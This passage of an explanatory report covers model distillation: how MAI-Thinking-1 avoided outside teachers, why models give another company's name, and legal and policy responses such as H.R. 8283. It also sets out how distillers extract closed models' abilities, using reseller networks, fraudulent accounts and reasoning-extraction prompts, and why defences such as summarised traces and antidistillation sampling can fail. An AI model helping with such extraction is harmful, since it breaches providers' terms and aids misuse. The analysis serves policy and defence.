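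Ninety billion stray tokens would teach less than a fine-tuning set of that size, because much of this text is product descriptions and similar material, and very little of it shows a model working through a hard problem. Small amounts of text that does show this are a greater risk, since researchers have produced large gains in reasoning from about a thousand examples.

Code may be the weakest point. It supplied 55% of MAI-Base-1's tokens, mostly from GitHub projects collected up to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. Microsoft AI's listed GitHub filters remove files produced by build tools, but none is designed to detect code written by a language model. The company also notes that GitHub holds many copies of public benchmarks, often with models' answers attached. It removed what it could find and calls its methods imperfect. Its statement that the model had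 not been trained on any reasoning traces is therefore best read as describing only what it chose to include.

This weakens the claim of independence without refuting it. DeepSeek's test with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before any reasoning model existed, showed that RL can produce some reasoning without traces from a reasoning model to copy. But Qwen2-Math-7B stayed far weaker than MAI-Thinking-1 after this training, so the test doesn't show how much stray text contributes to a strong model.

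### Why models give another company's name

Web text in the training data can lead a model to mistakenly call itself Claude or ChatGPT, so the mistake doesn't prove that the model was distilled from either. A language model has no separate record of who made it. It answers a question about its name as it answers any other, by continuing with words that are probable given its training text. Suppose that text contains 1,000 passages in which an assistant names itself: ChatGPT in 700, Claude in 200 and other names in 100. With no further training, the model would call itself ChatGPT about 70% of the time. A new company's model would hardly ever give its own name, because nobody had written about the model when the company collected the data.

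Developers correct this by training the model on text about itself or by putting its name in the instructions that precede each conversation. PleIAs, for instance, added documents about its own models to the material it used to generate training data. A model that learned its name from English examples may still give the wrong one in another language, and a model that relies on the instructions may do so when a user removes them.

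The mistake is still some evidence of distillation. Suppose that 90% of models fine-tuned on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 30% of models which met Claude only on the web do so too. An investigator who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of fine-tuning at

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.3} = 75\%$$

These rates are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of the real ones. A model calling itself "Claude" is probably stronger evidence of distillation than one calling itself "ChatGPT", since ChatGPT's answers have been on the web longer and there are more of them. A model giving its own correct name is weak evidence either way. A developer that deliberately trains on Claude's answers can delete every example that contains the word "Claude".

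### Outside models that sort data

Microsoft used two of Alibaba's open-weight models to prepare its training text. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B turned each web page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Microsoft trained its own classifiers on those numbers to judge a page's topic, quality and educational value, and used similar numbers to find near-duplicates in its code. The larger model, Qwen3-30B, scored pages about programming, using a prompt that Microsoft tuned on about 2,000 human labels. Those pages came to 233 billion tokens after filtering.

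None of this put Qwen's words into the training data. When a language model extracted text from a page, it could only keep or remove existing passages. A decision to keep or discard a page conveys at most one bit of information about it, while a page of reasoning written by a teacher conveys a whole method. Selection across billions of pages can still influence the new model. If Qwen's models consistently rate one style of explanation too highly, the new model will see more of that style. But people wrote the explanations, and the new model still has to learn from them by itself.

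### Outside models that write tasks and grade answers

Microsoft's ban on synthetic text covered pre-training and mid-training but not the tasks used for reinforcement learning. A language model picked out questions and answers in textbooks and rewrote many of them. A third of the science and mathematics problems began as proofs, which software cannot easily check, so a model turned them into questions with definite answers. Models also rewrote vague descriptions of software bugs and created about 130,000 tasks in imaginary settings such as travel booking. Microsoft AI does not say which company's models did this work.

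Microsoft also doesn't name the models that acted as judges throughout RL. The only judges it names, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, appear in its descriptions of how it tested models. This doesn't show that OpenAI's models supplied the rewards. But if an outside model did supply them, MAI-Thinking-1 learned partly from another company's grades, which is third-party distillation if the term covers grades as well as text. Microsoft's claim to have avoided distillation might still be true in the narrower sense that it never trained on another model's answers.

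How much a model can learn from a judge model depends on what the judge grades. In mathematics, Microsoft's judges compared the model's final answer with a known one, so they could pass on hardly any knowledge of their own. A judge that scores style from 0 to 2 passes on its stylistic preferences, although Microsoft combined such scores with a reward model trained only on human preferences. The honesty training relied more heavily on models. For factual questions, a model with access to a search engine or similar source wrote the reference answers in advance, and a judge rewarded MAI-Thinking-1 for agreeing with them. If another company's model wrote those answers, MAI-Thinking-1 could learn facts from it through the rewards without seeing its text.

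Conversation data raises a similar difficulty. Microsoft trained the model's style partly on prompts from its consumer Copilot service, which has long relied on OpenAI's models, and from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots from many companies. When these conversations have several turns, the earlier replies come from another developer's model. Microsoft does not say whether it kept those replies. Even if it kept them, the RL algorithm would have trained the model on its own next reply and used the earlier ones only as context.

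### Borrowed methods and second-hand teaching

MAI-Thinking-1 also depends on other developers' published research. Besides the prompt and the language reward from DeepSeek, Microsoft used a method Nvidia had described for compressing the model's internal data, and a technique from DeepSeek-V3.2 that keeps RL stable by ignoring tokens the model could not have chosen. Learning from a paper is not distillation, because no model's output enters the training data, but it saves some of the same work. This makes training without an outside teacher a good deal easier for the second company that tries it. Microsoft did not have to discover that RL alone could teach a base model to reason, because DeepSeek had already used the computing power to find out.

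It is harder to say whether a model had an outside teacher when the teaching was indirect. PleIAs did roughly the opposite of Microsoft's experiment and trained models entirely on model-written text. It started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned two helper models on examples from a leading language model that it does not name. The helpers then wrote nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers based on the articles. The final models were trained on the helpers' text, so the leading model influenced them only indirectly. PleIAs has published the data, so another developer could now train on it without querying a closed model.

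*It's All Training* suggests that small models lose a lot of performance without such text. The paper compares three models with the same architecture and 600 million parameters, trained on the synthetic data, Wikipedia and educational PDFs respectively. The last two also received a short round of fine-tuning so that they could answer questions. The model trained on synthetic data scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions, though more thorough fine-tuning of the others might have narrowed the gap. The paper also reports that the synthetic model did worse on tests that need broad knowledge of the web, which the selected articles did not cover. A company that can train on 30 trillion tokens of human text and do long RL runs gives up much less by refusing a teacher than one that can train on only a few billion tokens.

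### Grades of avoidance

Developers can therefore avoid outside teachers to different degrees. The table runs from the strictest standard to the loosest.

| Standard | What it requires | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|
| No outside influence | No other company's model writes, grades or selects anything used in training | No developer of a leading model has shown that it does |
| No outside text or grades | The developer filters model-written text out of its data and lets no outside model write tasks or judge attempts, though outside models may sort data | MAI-Thinking-1 in pre-training and mid-training, as far as its filters work; unknown for its RL |
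| No outside answers by choice | The developer never deliberately trains on another model's answers or reasoning, but may accept stray web text and outside judges | MAI-Thinking-1 as a whole; DeepSeek-R1-Zero; ByteDance, if its practice matches its stated policy |
| Permitted teachers only | The developer trains on outside models' outputs only where the owners allow it | Inkling |
| No restriction | The developer also uses outputs whose owners forbid it | xAI, to judge by Elon Musk's testimony; Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek in its later work, if Anthropic's accusations are correct |

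A single grade can hide differences between training stages. R1-Zero's rewards came entirely from rules, which is stricter than Microsoft's use of unnamed judges, but Microsoft did more to keep other models' text out of pre-training. ByteDance is the hardest to grade because it has not said whether its policy covers judges, synthetic tasks or text rewritten by outside models.

How strictly a company should avoid teachers depends on its reason for avoiding them. A company that worries about breaking contracts can use any teacher whose terms permit it. One that wants its researchers to learn how to produce abilities themselves should not train on answers from outside models, but it loses little by using Qwen to sort web pages. A company that wants to exclude every habit of another model needs the strictest standard. The surest way to come close is to train only on text from before late 2022,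 but the model would then know nothing of later events or software. Newer text becomes harder to clean each year. If the web continues to change at its recent rate, about a third of pages will contain model-written text by August 2027.

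## Whether outputs can be protected from use in training

An answer that helps a customer also makes a good training example. A proof with every step explained is useful to a mathematician and to a student model for the same reason, and Javaheri and colleagues point out that removing steps would harm both. The owner of a closed model can show customers less, verify their identities, alter the answers slightly, or look afterwards for signs that somebody trained a model on them, but each measure has some drawback for honest customers.

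Providers also can't easily tell why a customer wants an answer. Someone who asks a model to explain how it graded an essay may be collecting training data or just checking the grade. This is why the Frontier Model Forum calls detection a significant technical challenge.

### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers of paid services have restricted access to the probability of each token because of the risk of extraction. This prevents distillers from using methods that compare a student's probabilities with the teacher's, including on-policy distillation, but they can still fine-tune on the teacher's text. Ordinary customers also lose a way to see how confident the model was in each word, which helped them catch doubtful answers.

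Most owners of closed reasoning models also hide the full reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary of it, along with the complete final answer. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed that the company also summarises what the model writes between tool calls. Summaries make the model less transparent to customers, because they may leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

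Summaries seem to protect less than they first appear to. Researchers usually test a defence by fine-tuning a student on the protected outputs and measuring the student straight away. Javaheri and colleagues also trained their students with reinforcement learning, as a serious developer would. Most of the protection then disappeared, and the students improved about as much as those trained on full traces. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the result may not hold for every ability. But a summary that shows a customer how the model solved a problem also reveals some of the method, and the researchers conclude that any defence that reveals this much is probably ineffective.

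### Looking for unusual traffic

A single request rarely shows that somebody is distilling a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which thousands of businesses might send in some form. The company suspects distillation when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Other signs include synchronised requests and shared payment methods. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect these patterns and attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

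The number of accounts makes this difficult. The three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily have that many, so the company has to find links between accounts instead of judging each one separately.

Anthropic has not given error rates for these classifiers, but an invented example shows why they matter. A company has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. Its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It therefore flags 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01% and the detector still caught 950 distillers, it would flag only about 100 innocent customers, and nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to distillers. A company that suspends accounts automatically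 needs a false-alarm rate closer to 0.01%, and will probably miss more distillers as a result.

Detection can also come too late. MiniMax had already received millions of answers by the time Anthropic caught it, and Anthropic could not take them back. Detection works best against developers that need a steady supply of answers. A developer that needs only a few thousand examples may finish before any pattern emerges.

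### Checking who the customer is

Verification requires customers to prove who they are before they get access or a high usage limit. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudulent customers exploited most often. Chinese laboratories cannot buy access to Claude directly, so they go through resellers. Anthropic found one network of resellers that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost.

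The company has not published figures on how many distillers the new checks stop. The checks can make false accounts harder to create, but they also delay students, small companies and independent researchers, who are less likely than large firms to have the required documents. A stricter service may also have to store more personal data.

Companies can make detection and verification more effective by sharing what they find. Anthropic exchanges technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, so a customer that one company bans may have more trouble opening an account with another. But because the companies are competitors, antitrust law limits how far they may coordinate.

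### Altering answers so that they teach less

Some researchers try to keep a model's answers useful to readers while making them worse as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, in which the teacher chooses words that should make a student trained on them perform worse. The teacher's owner cannot know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small stand-in called a proxy.

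The owner first works out which change to the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ would most increase its loss on a chosen set of problems. Call that direction $g$. The owner then makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny step $\epsilon$ in that direction, which leaves the copy slightly worse at the problems. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, the software scores each candidate $y$ by comparing the two copies:

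$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p(y;\,\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(y;\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

A token scores highly if the worse copy favours it more than the original does. A student that trains on such tokens should therefore become more like the worse copy. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's ordinary probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes normally.

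For example, a teacher with $\tau = 1$ might assign probabilities of 60% and 38% to two good words and 2% to a bad one. If $\lambda\Delta$ is $-0.5$ for the first word and $+0.5$ for the other two, the probabilities become about 36%, 61% and 3%. The second good word is now the most likely, and the bad one is still unlikely. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but a long solution contains thousands of word choices, and at higher $\lambda$ the teacher starts to get more problems wrong.

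Savani and colleagues tested the method with a seven-billion-parameter teacher and a three-billion-parameter student from a different model family. The teacher still solved 70% of the mathematics problems, but students trained on its answers became worse than they were before distillation. When the researchers tried to get the same effect by making the teacher's word choice more random, its accuracy fell to 20%, so antidistillation sampling is much better than adding noise. At milder settings, Libon and colleagues reported that the teacher lost about 20% of its accuracy while the student lost 40%. The method also requires extra computation, because the software must run both copies of the proxy for every token.

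Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% relative loss in the teacher's performance would probably be too much for a company to deploy. They altered the teacher's answers at three strengths, which cut its performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and tested each on a student with half a billion parameters. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After RL, the students trained on the two milder versions almost completely caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. They also did better than a model that had received only RL, so the altered answers had still helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher perform too poorly to be worth buying.

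Later work has refined the idea without removing this trade-off. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes antidistillation sampling and a related method, defensive output generation, in one mathematical framework. The two methods differ in the changes they allow and the students they are meant to defend against. The second difference matters a great deal, because small, realistic changes in the assumptions about the distiller can reverse the conclusion about whether antidistillation sampling works, as Libon and colleagues found. They want every claim about a defence to state how many requests the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has and which features of the service it can use. Otherwise, they warn, companies and regulators may rely on defences that don't work and neglect better ones.

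Companies already alter some of their models' outputs. For example, the leaked Claude Code source showed that Anthropic's service adds invented tools to the hidden instructions in some sessions, which Libon and colleagues classify as a defence of this type. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences based on a whole batch of requests could work better than changing single answers.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

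A watermark doesn't prevent distillation, but it may help to prove it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each position in a text. The model slightly favours one half, whose tokens researchers call green. Text from other sources should contain about 50% green tokens. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens $G$ among $T$ tokens and calculate

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

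A text of 1,000 tokens with 560 green ones has a $z$ of 3.8. Chance alone would produce a result that high about once in 14,000 texts, if each token is an independent draw.

A student trained on watermarked answers may learn a weaker form of the same preference. To test for it, an investigator has the student write new text and counts the green tokens again. Suppose the student uses green tokens 51% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, chance alone would produce that share or a higher one about a quarter of the time, so the result would be almost no evidence. With 100,000 tokens, $z$ should be about 6.3. If the investigator accuses only models with $z$ above 4, the test will wrongly flag about one in 30,000 models without the preference and miss about 1% of students with it.

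Those error rates account only for chance variation in the count. A positive result doesn't show whether a developer bought answers in breach of its contract or collected the same answers from public web pages. With so much model-written text on the web, an innocent developer could easily collect some that carries a watermark. The preference may also become too weak to detect when watermarked text is a small part of the student's data or when a lot of other training follows. If the teacher only graded the student's work, the student has no watermarked text to learn from.

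A watermark that favours some words over others can also make the teacher's answers slightly worse. The owner can reduce this effect by weakening the watermark, but then needs more text to detect it.

Fingerprints are traits of a model's output, such as unusual phrases or mistakes, that identify the model without a secret key. A model calling itself Claude is a crude example. The false-positive rate of this fingerprint is unknown, and suitable models for comparison are hard to find because nearly every recent developer has trained on web text that includes some of Claude's answers. A fingerprint may therefore justify a closer investigation, but it is weak proof of distillation.

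### Terms of service and open licences

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. The companies can enforce this rule by closing an account, without first proving anything in court. But a contract binds only the parties that agreed to it, so a company has a much weaker claim against somebody who finds the outputs on the open web.

Open-weight licences are usually far more permissive. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and expressly permitted developers to distil it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use the similarly broad Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI therefore permits distillation from its open-weight models, although it prohibits distillation from the models it sells. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial products to display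 the model's name.

Meta's licences have been stricter. Until Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta did not let developers use Llama outputs to improve other language models. It then began to allow this, provided that the name of any distributed model trained on those outputs starts with "Llama". A developer that uses several teachers has to comply with all their licences, which is much easier if it has recorded which teacher wrote each example.

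### Copyright, trade secrets and contracts in court

Copyright does little to protect the owner of a teacher model. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025, and no person writes a model's answer in the usual sense. Even if an answer were copyrighted, OpenAI's terms would normally give the rights to the customer who requested it. Copyright also protects a text's wording but not the methods it describes, which are mainly what a distiller wants.

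A copyright claim would also be awkward for companies that are defending copyright lawsuits over their training data. In June 2025, Anthropic persuaded a federal judge that training Claude on books was fair use, although the judge did not excuse its library of pirated copies. A developer that wins with this argument makes it harder for itself to object when others train on its models' outputs.

To win a trade secret claim, the owner must show that it took reasonable steps to keep valuable information secret and that the defendant obtained it by improper means. A model's weights easily qualify as a secret, but a distiller never gets them. It gets only the model's answers, which are hard to call secret because the company sells them to millions of people. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also does not count reverse engineering as improper means. This helps explain why LawAI thought such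 a claim very unlikely to succeed.

The company would have a stronger claim over its hidden reasoning traces than over ordinary answers, because it withholds the traces from all its customers. The Act also counts misrepresentation as an improper means, so a developer that used false accounts to obtain the traces would be in a weaker position than one that bought ordinary answers. Summarising the traces may therefore help the company more in court than as a technical barrier.

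A contract claim is simpler in principle. The owner has to identify who accepted the terms, show that this party trained a competing model on the answers, and prove a loss. The last step could be the hardest, because the distiller paid for its tokens. The owner would have to argue that it lost customers to the student model, and then separate the teacher's contribution from that of the distiller's own data, engineering and RL. Researchers cannot yet measure the teacher's contribution for a model of Kimi K3's size. Even if the owner wins, it may be unable to collect damages from a company with no American assets.

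The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that neither trade secret law nor the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorised computer access, is likely to be enough against industrial-scale, state-affiliated distillation. This is much less certain for disputes between American companies. For instance, OpenAI could cite Elon Musk's testimony in a contract claim against xAI.

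### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Members of Congress have proposed sanctions to reach foreign developers that private lawsuits can't. The main bill is H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April 2026. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers closed models with American owners. It creates the legal category of a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a model's capabilities without permission to develop or improve another one. The activity qualifies if the customer

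- gets past access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions,
- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or
- breaks terms that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs.

Any one of these is enough. Officials could infer the customer's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its requests, including whether they coincided with the development of another model, so they could name a Chinese laboratory without seeing inside it. The release dates of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 show how much can depend on such an inference.

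Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to assess which foreign organisations had carried out attacks and which had supplied fraudulent accounts. The Commerce Department would have another 30 days to report to Congress and publish advice on preventing attacks. Officials would maintain a public list of attackers and vote on adding companies to the Entity List. The president could freeze property under American jurisdiction. Resellers of accounts could face the same penalties, but the bill protects services that only help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression.

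The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost of running the scheme at $35 million up to 2031, including five full-time staff. The office expects the law to affect "very few additional people and entities". The law could still work with so few targets, because only a few companies can train a leading model and sanctions against one of them could deter the others. But the bill applies only to foreign people and organisations, so it would not cover an American company that distils a rival's model.

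The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April, IAPS reports. In June, Huizenga proposed adding it to a larger bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Congress had apparently not passed it by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged lawmakers to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

### Voluntary standards, information sharing and the White House

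A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would create voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks instead of imposing penalties. Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides announced it in October 2026, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards. The bill covers organisations based in Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, or acting for companies there, and NIST's director could designate others. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Harrigan worries these countries will copy American models at 5 to 10% of the cost, then use the savings to overtake the United States.

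NIST would have to define a distillation attack before writing the standards, and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange of data among open-model developers. A careful definition might be the most useful result, since companies can already adopt most of the defences. Smaller companies would gain more from the standards than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their own security teams.

Another bill addresses the companies' fear of antitrust law. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July, would let AI companies share information about distillation and other security threats and coordinate their response (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial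 Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they coordinated. Sharing information could help them connect accounts that look harmless to each company separately. It could also let them agree on which customers to distrust, so the ban on boycotts is an important protection for start-ups.

The executive branch has so far been more willing to accuse companies of distillation than to punish them for it. Its April memorandum, NSTM-4, made foreign distillation a national security matter, but IAPS argued that it still needed specific ways to hold companies to account and plans to enforce them. The institute recommends considering the Entity List and a 2022 law that allows sanctions for the theft of American intellectual property, both of which the government could use without a new bill. In June, however, Collins (2026) reported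 in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the White House had held back from adding Chinese firms to the Entity List before President Trump met Xi Jinping, to avoid raising tensions. In November, months after the Treasury secretary's threat against Moonshot, Hansen was still asking for Chinese laboratories to go on the list. A laboratory may reasonably conclude that its risk of punishment depends more on trade diplomacy than on the evidence against it.

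### Licensed teachers and lawful research

Companies could also sell the right to distil, as Sequoia Capital has proposed. H.R. 8283 already allows for this by exempting training that the model's owner has authorised. A licence could also include data that ordinary customers don't get, such as token probabilities or full reasoning traces, which would let buyers use the cheaper on-policy methods.

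A licence to build an independent competitor would permit much more than the distillation services that OpenAI and others already sell. It would have to compete with open-weight teachers that cost nothing to license. Since the strongest model is often not the best teacher, many buyers might decide that a free one is good enough. The most valuable licences would probably cover abilities in which closed models are far ahead, which their owners have the most reason to keep to themselves. A Western start-up might follow the rules if it could buy a licence, but Chinese laboratories that the owners refuse to serve would not have that option.

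The Center for Data Innovation supports H.R. 8283 in principle but thinks the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. Private companies write those terms and can change them at any time, and each change would alter what the government may punish.

Javaheri and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford, tested whether student models could learn reasoning from Claude, GPT and Gemini models despite the companies' defences. They reported the results to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which agreed to publication. Under the bill as introduced, a foreign group that did similar work without permission could count as an attacker if the terms prohibited it, even if the group used its own name and paid for every answer. A company could then discourage research that might embarrass it by refusing permission.

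Officials would be unlikely to impose sanctions on a university for a small experiment, but researchers may avoid work that is legal only if officials choose not to act. Congress could reduce this problem by limiting sanctions to customers who use fraud or get past access controls, and leaving ordinary breaches of terms to contract law. It could also exempt small studies meant to test a model's safety or defences. The narrower sanctions would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes, since those relied on false accounts.

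### What each measure can slow

The measures work against different distillers, and none of them covers every method.

| Measure | Distillation it can slow | Distillation it hardly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding token probabilities | On-policy distillation and probability matching with closed teachers | Fine-tuning on text |
| Summarising reasoning traces | Fine-tuning on traces, if the developer does little RL afterwards | Training on final answers, working code or grades |
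| Detecting traffic and verifying customers | Campaigns that need millions of exchanges | Small, carefully chosen sets of examples |
| Altering answers | Simple imitation with no further training | Distillation followed by RL, unless the answers become very poor |
| Watermarks | Distillation by companies that fear exposure | Training on grades |
| Terms and contract claims | Distillation by companies with American assets or a reputation to protect | Distillation by companies beyond the reach of US courts |
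| Entity List and sanctions | Distillation by foreign companies that need American technology, customers or finance | Distillation by American companies |

Owners can make large campaigns slower and more expensive by combining these measures. For example, withholding probabilities forces a distiller to collect text, and collecting enough for a broad range of abilities creates traffic that the owner may notice. Detection can then supply evidence for a lawsuit or sanctions. It is much harder to stop a distiller from collecting a small dataset, which can be enough to improve a student's reasoning. None of the measures prevents a developer from downloading an open-weight model with a permissive licence and distilling it on its own computers, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5.

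## How distillation affects the spread of capability

A capability becomes widely available once an open-weight model has it, because anyone can then run that model, adapt it or train other models on its outputs. Estimates from 2026 place open-weight models anywhere from about two to ten months behind closed ones. Distillation probably shortens this lag, but so do published research and good engineering. American officials and people close to Chinese developers disagree about which matters most.

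### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the delay by taking an open-weight model's score and finding the earliest date on which a closed model scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

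The measured delay depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and the delay then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Earlier releases show no steady trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

The research group Epoch AI instead averages the gap over time. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. An earlier estimate by the group was three months. Figures for single models are much less certain. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would put it at least eight months behind, since GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, while a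 score at the top would put it ahead of every closed model on sale in April 2026.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, found a longer delay. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each task, so that the chance of success is

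$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. On CAISI's published scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

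DeepSeek's own results suggest a delay of only two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
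| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public tests but falls well behind on the others. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. On another Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. So the choice of tests alone can change the estimate for one model by about six months.

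Developers may have trained on public test questions, or on exercises that resemble them. Distillation could add to this effect. A developer can have a teacher answer thousands of questions in the style of a popular benchmark, and a student can learn a narrow skill from a few thousand examples. The private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

The delay also varies by field. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3.

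All these estimates start from a closed model's public release, although its owner may have had the capability for some time. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a chart Anthropic published in December includes unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model is clearly stronger than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model available to customers. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the laboratories' internal models than behind their released ones.

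### The route from a closed model to other developers

Distillation can carry a capability from a closed model to developers who have never used that model:

1. A laboratory releases a closed model with a new ability, and customers can begin to query it.
2. Another developer collects its answers, with or without permission, and fine-tunes a base model on them.
3. That developer adds its own reinforcement learning and publishes the finished model's weights under a permissive licence.
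4. Other companies download the model and lawfully use it as a teacher.
5. Some of them publish models or datasets of their own, which still more developers can train on.

Sequoia Capital describes capability moving from Western closed models to Chinese open weights, and then to Western post-training. Thinking Machines took the last of these steps when it used Kimi K2.5 to start Inkling's post-training. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Inkling appeared in July, so this step took about half a year. Published datasets can make later steps faster.

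The closed model's terms do not usually bind a developer at the fourth step, but that developer may not get the full ability. If each student acquired 70% of its teacher's advantage at some task, the second student would have 49% of the original advantage, unless RL or better data made up the difference. Nobody has publicly traced one ability through the whole chain. The American think tank SCSP maps a similar route through resellers in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but cautions that its diagram illustrates a mechanism, not every model's history.

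Distillation can shorten only part of the delay. A developer cannot query the stronger model before its release. After distilling, the developer still has to run RL, test the result and decide when to publish. Distillation saves time mainly between the second and third steps.

### Industrial use in China

Chinese companies have written software to automate distillation and have specialist workers prepare the training material, according to the Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that AsiaOne published in November 2026. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to an expensive query. An American model answers each difficult question once, and a Chinese team keeps the useful answers to train a local system.

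The student models in these records are often small and specialised. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. Government documents promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper to deploy in factories. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army also distil large models into specialised ones that run locally with little computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj News in *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*.

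The review is therefore good evidence that distillation spreads existing abilities into cheap, practical systems, but much weaker evidence about how Chinese developers caught up at the frontier. A collection of documents about distillation can't show how many developers depend on it, or how good each student would have been without its American teacher. A paper on a small model built with GPT-4o also reveals little about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

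### What narrowed the gap between American and Chinese models

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

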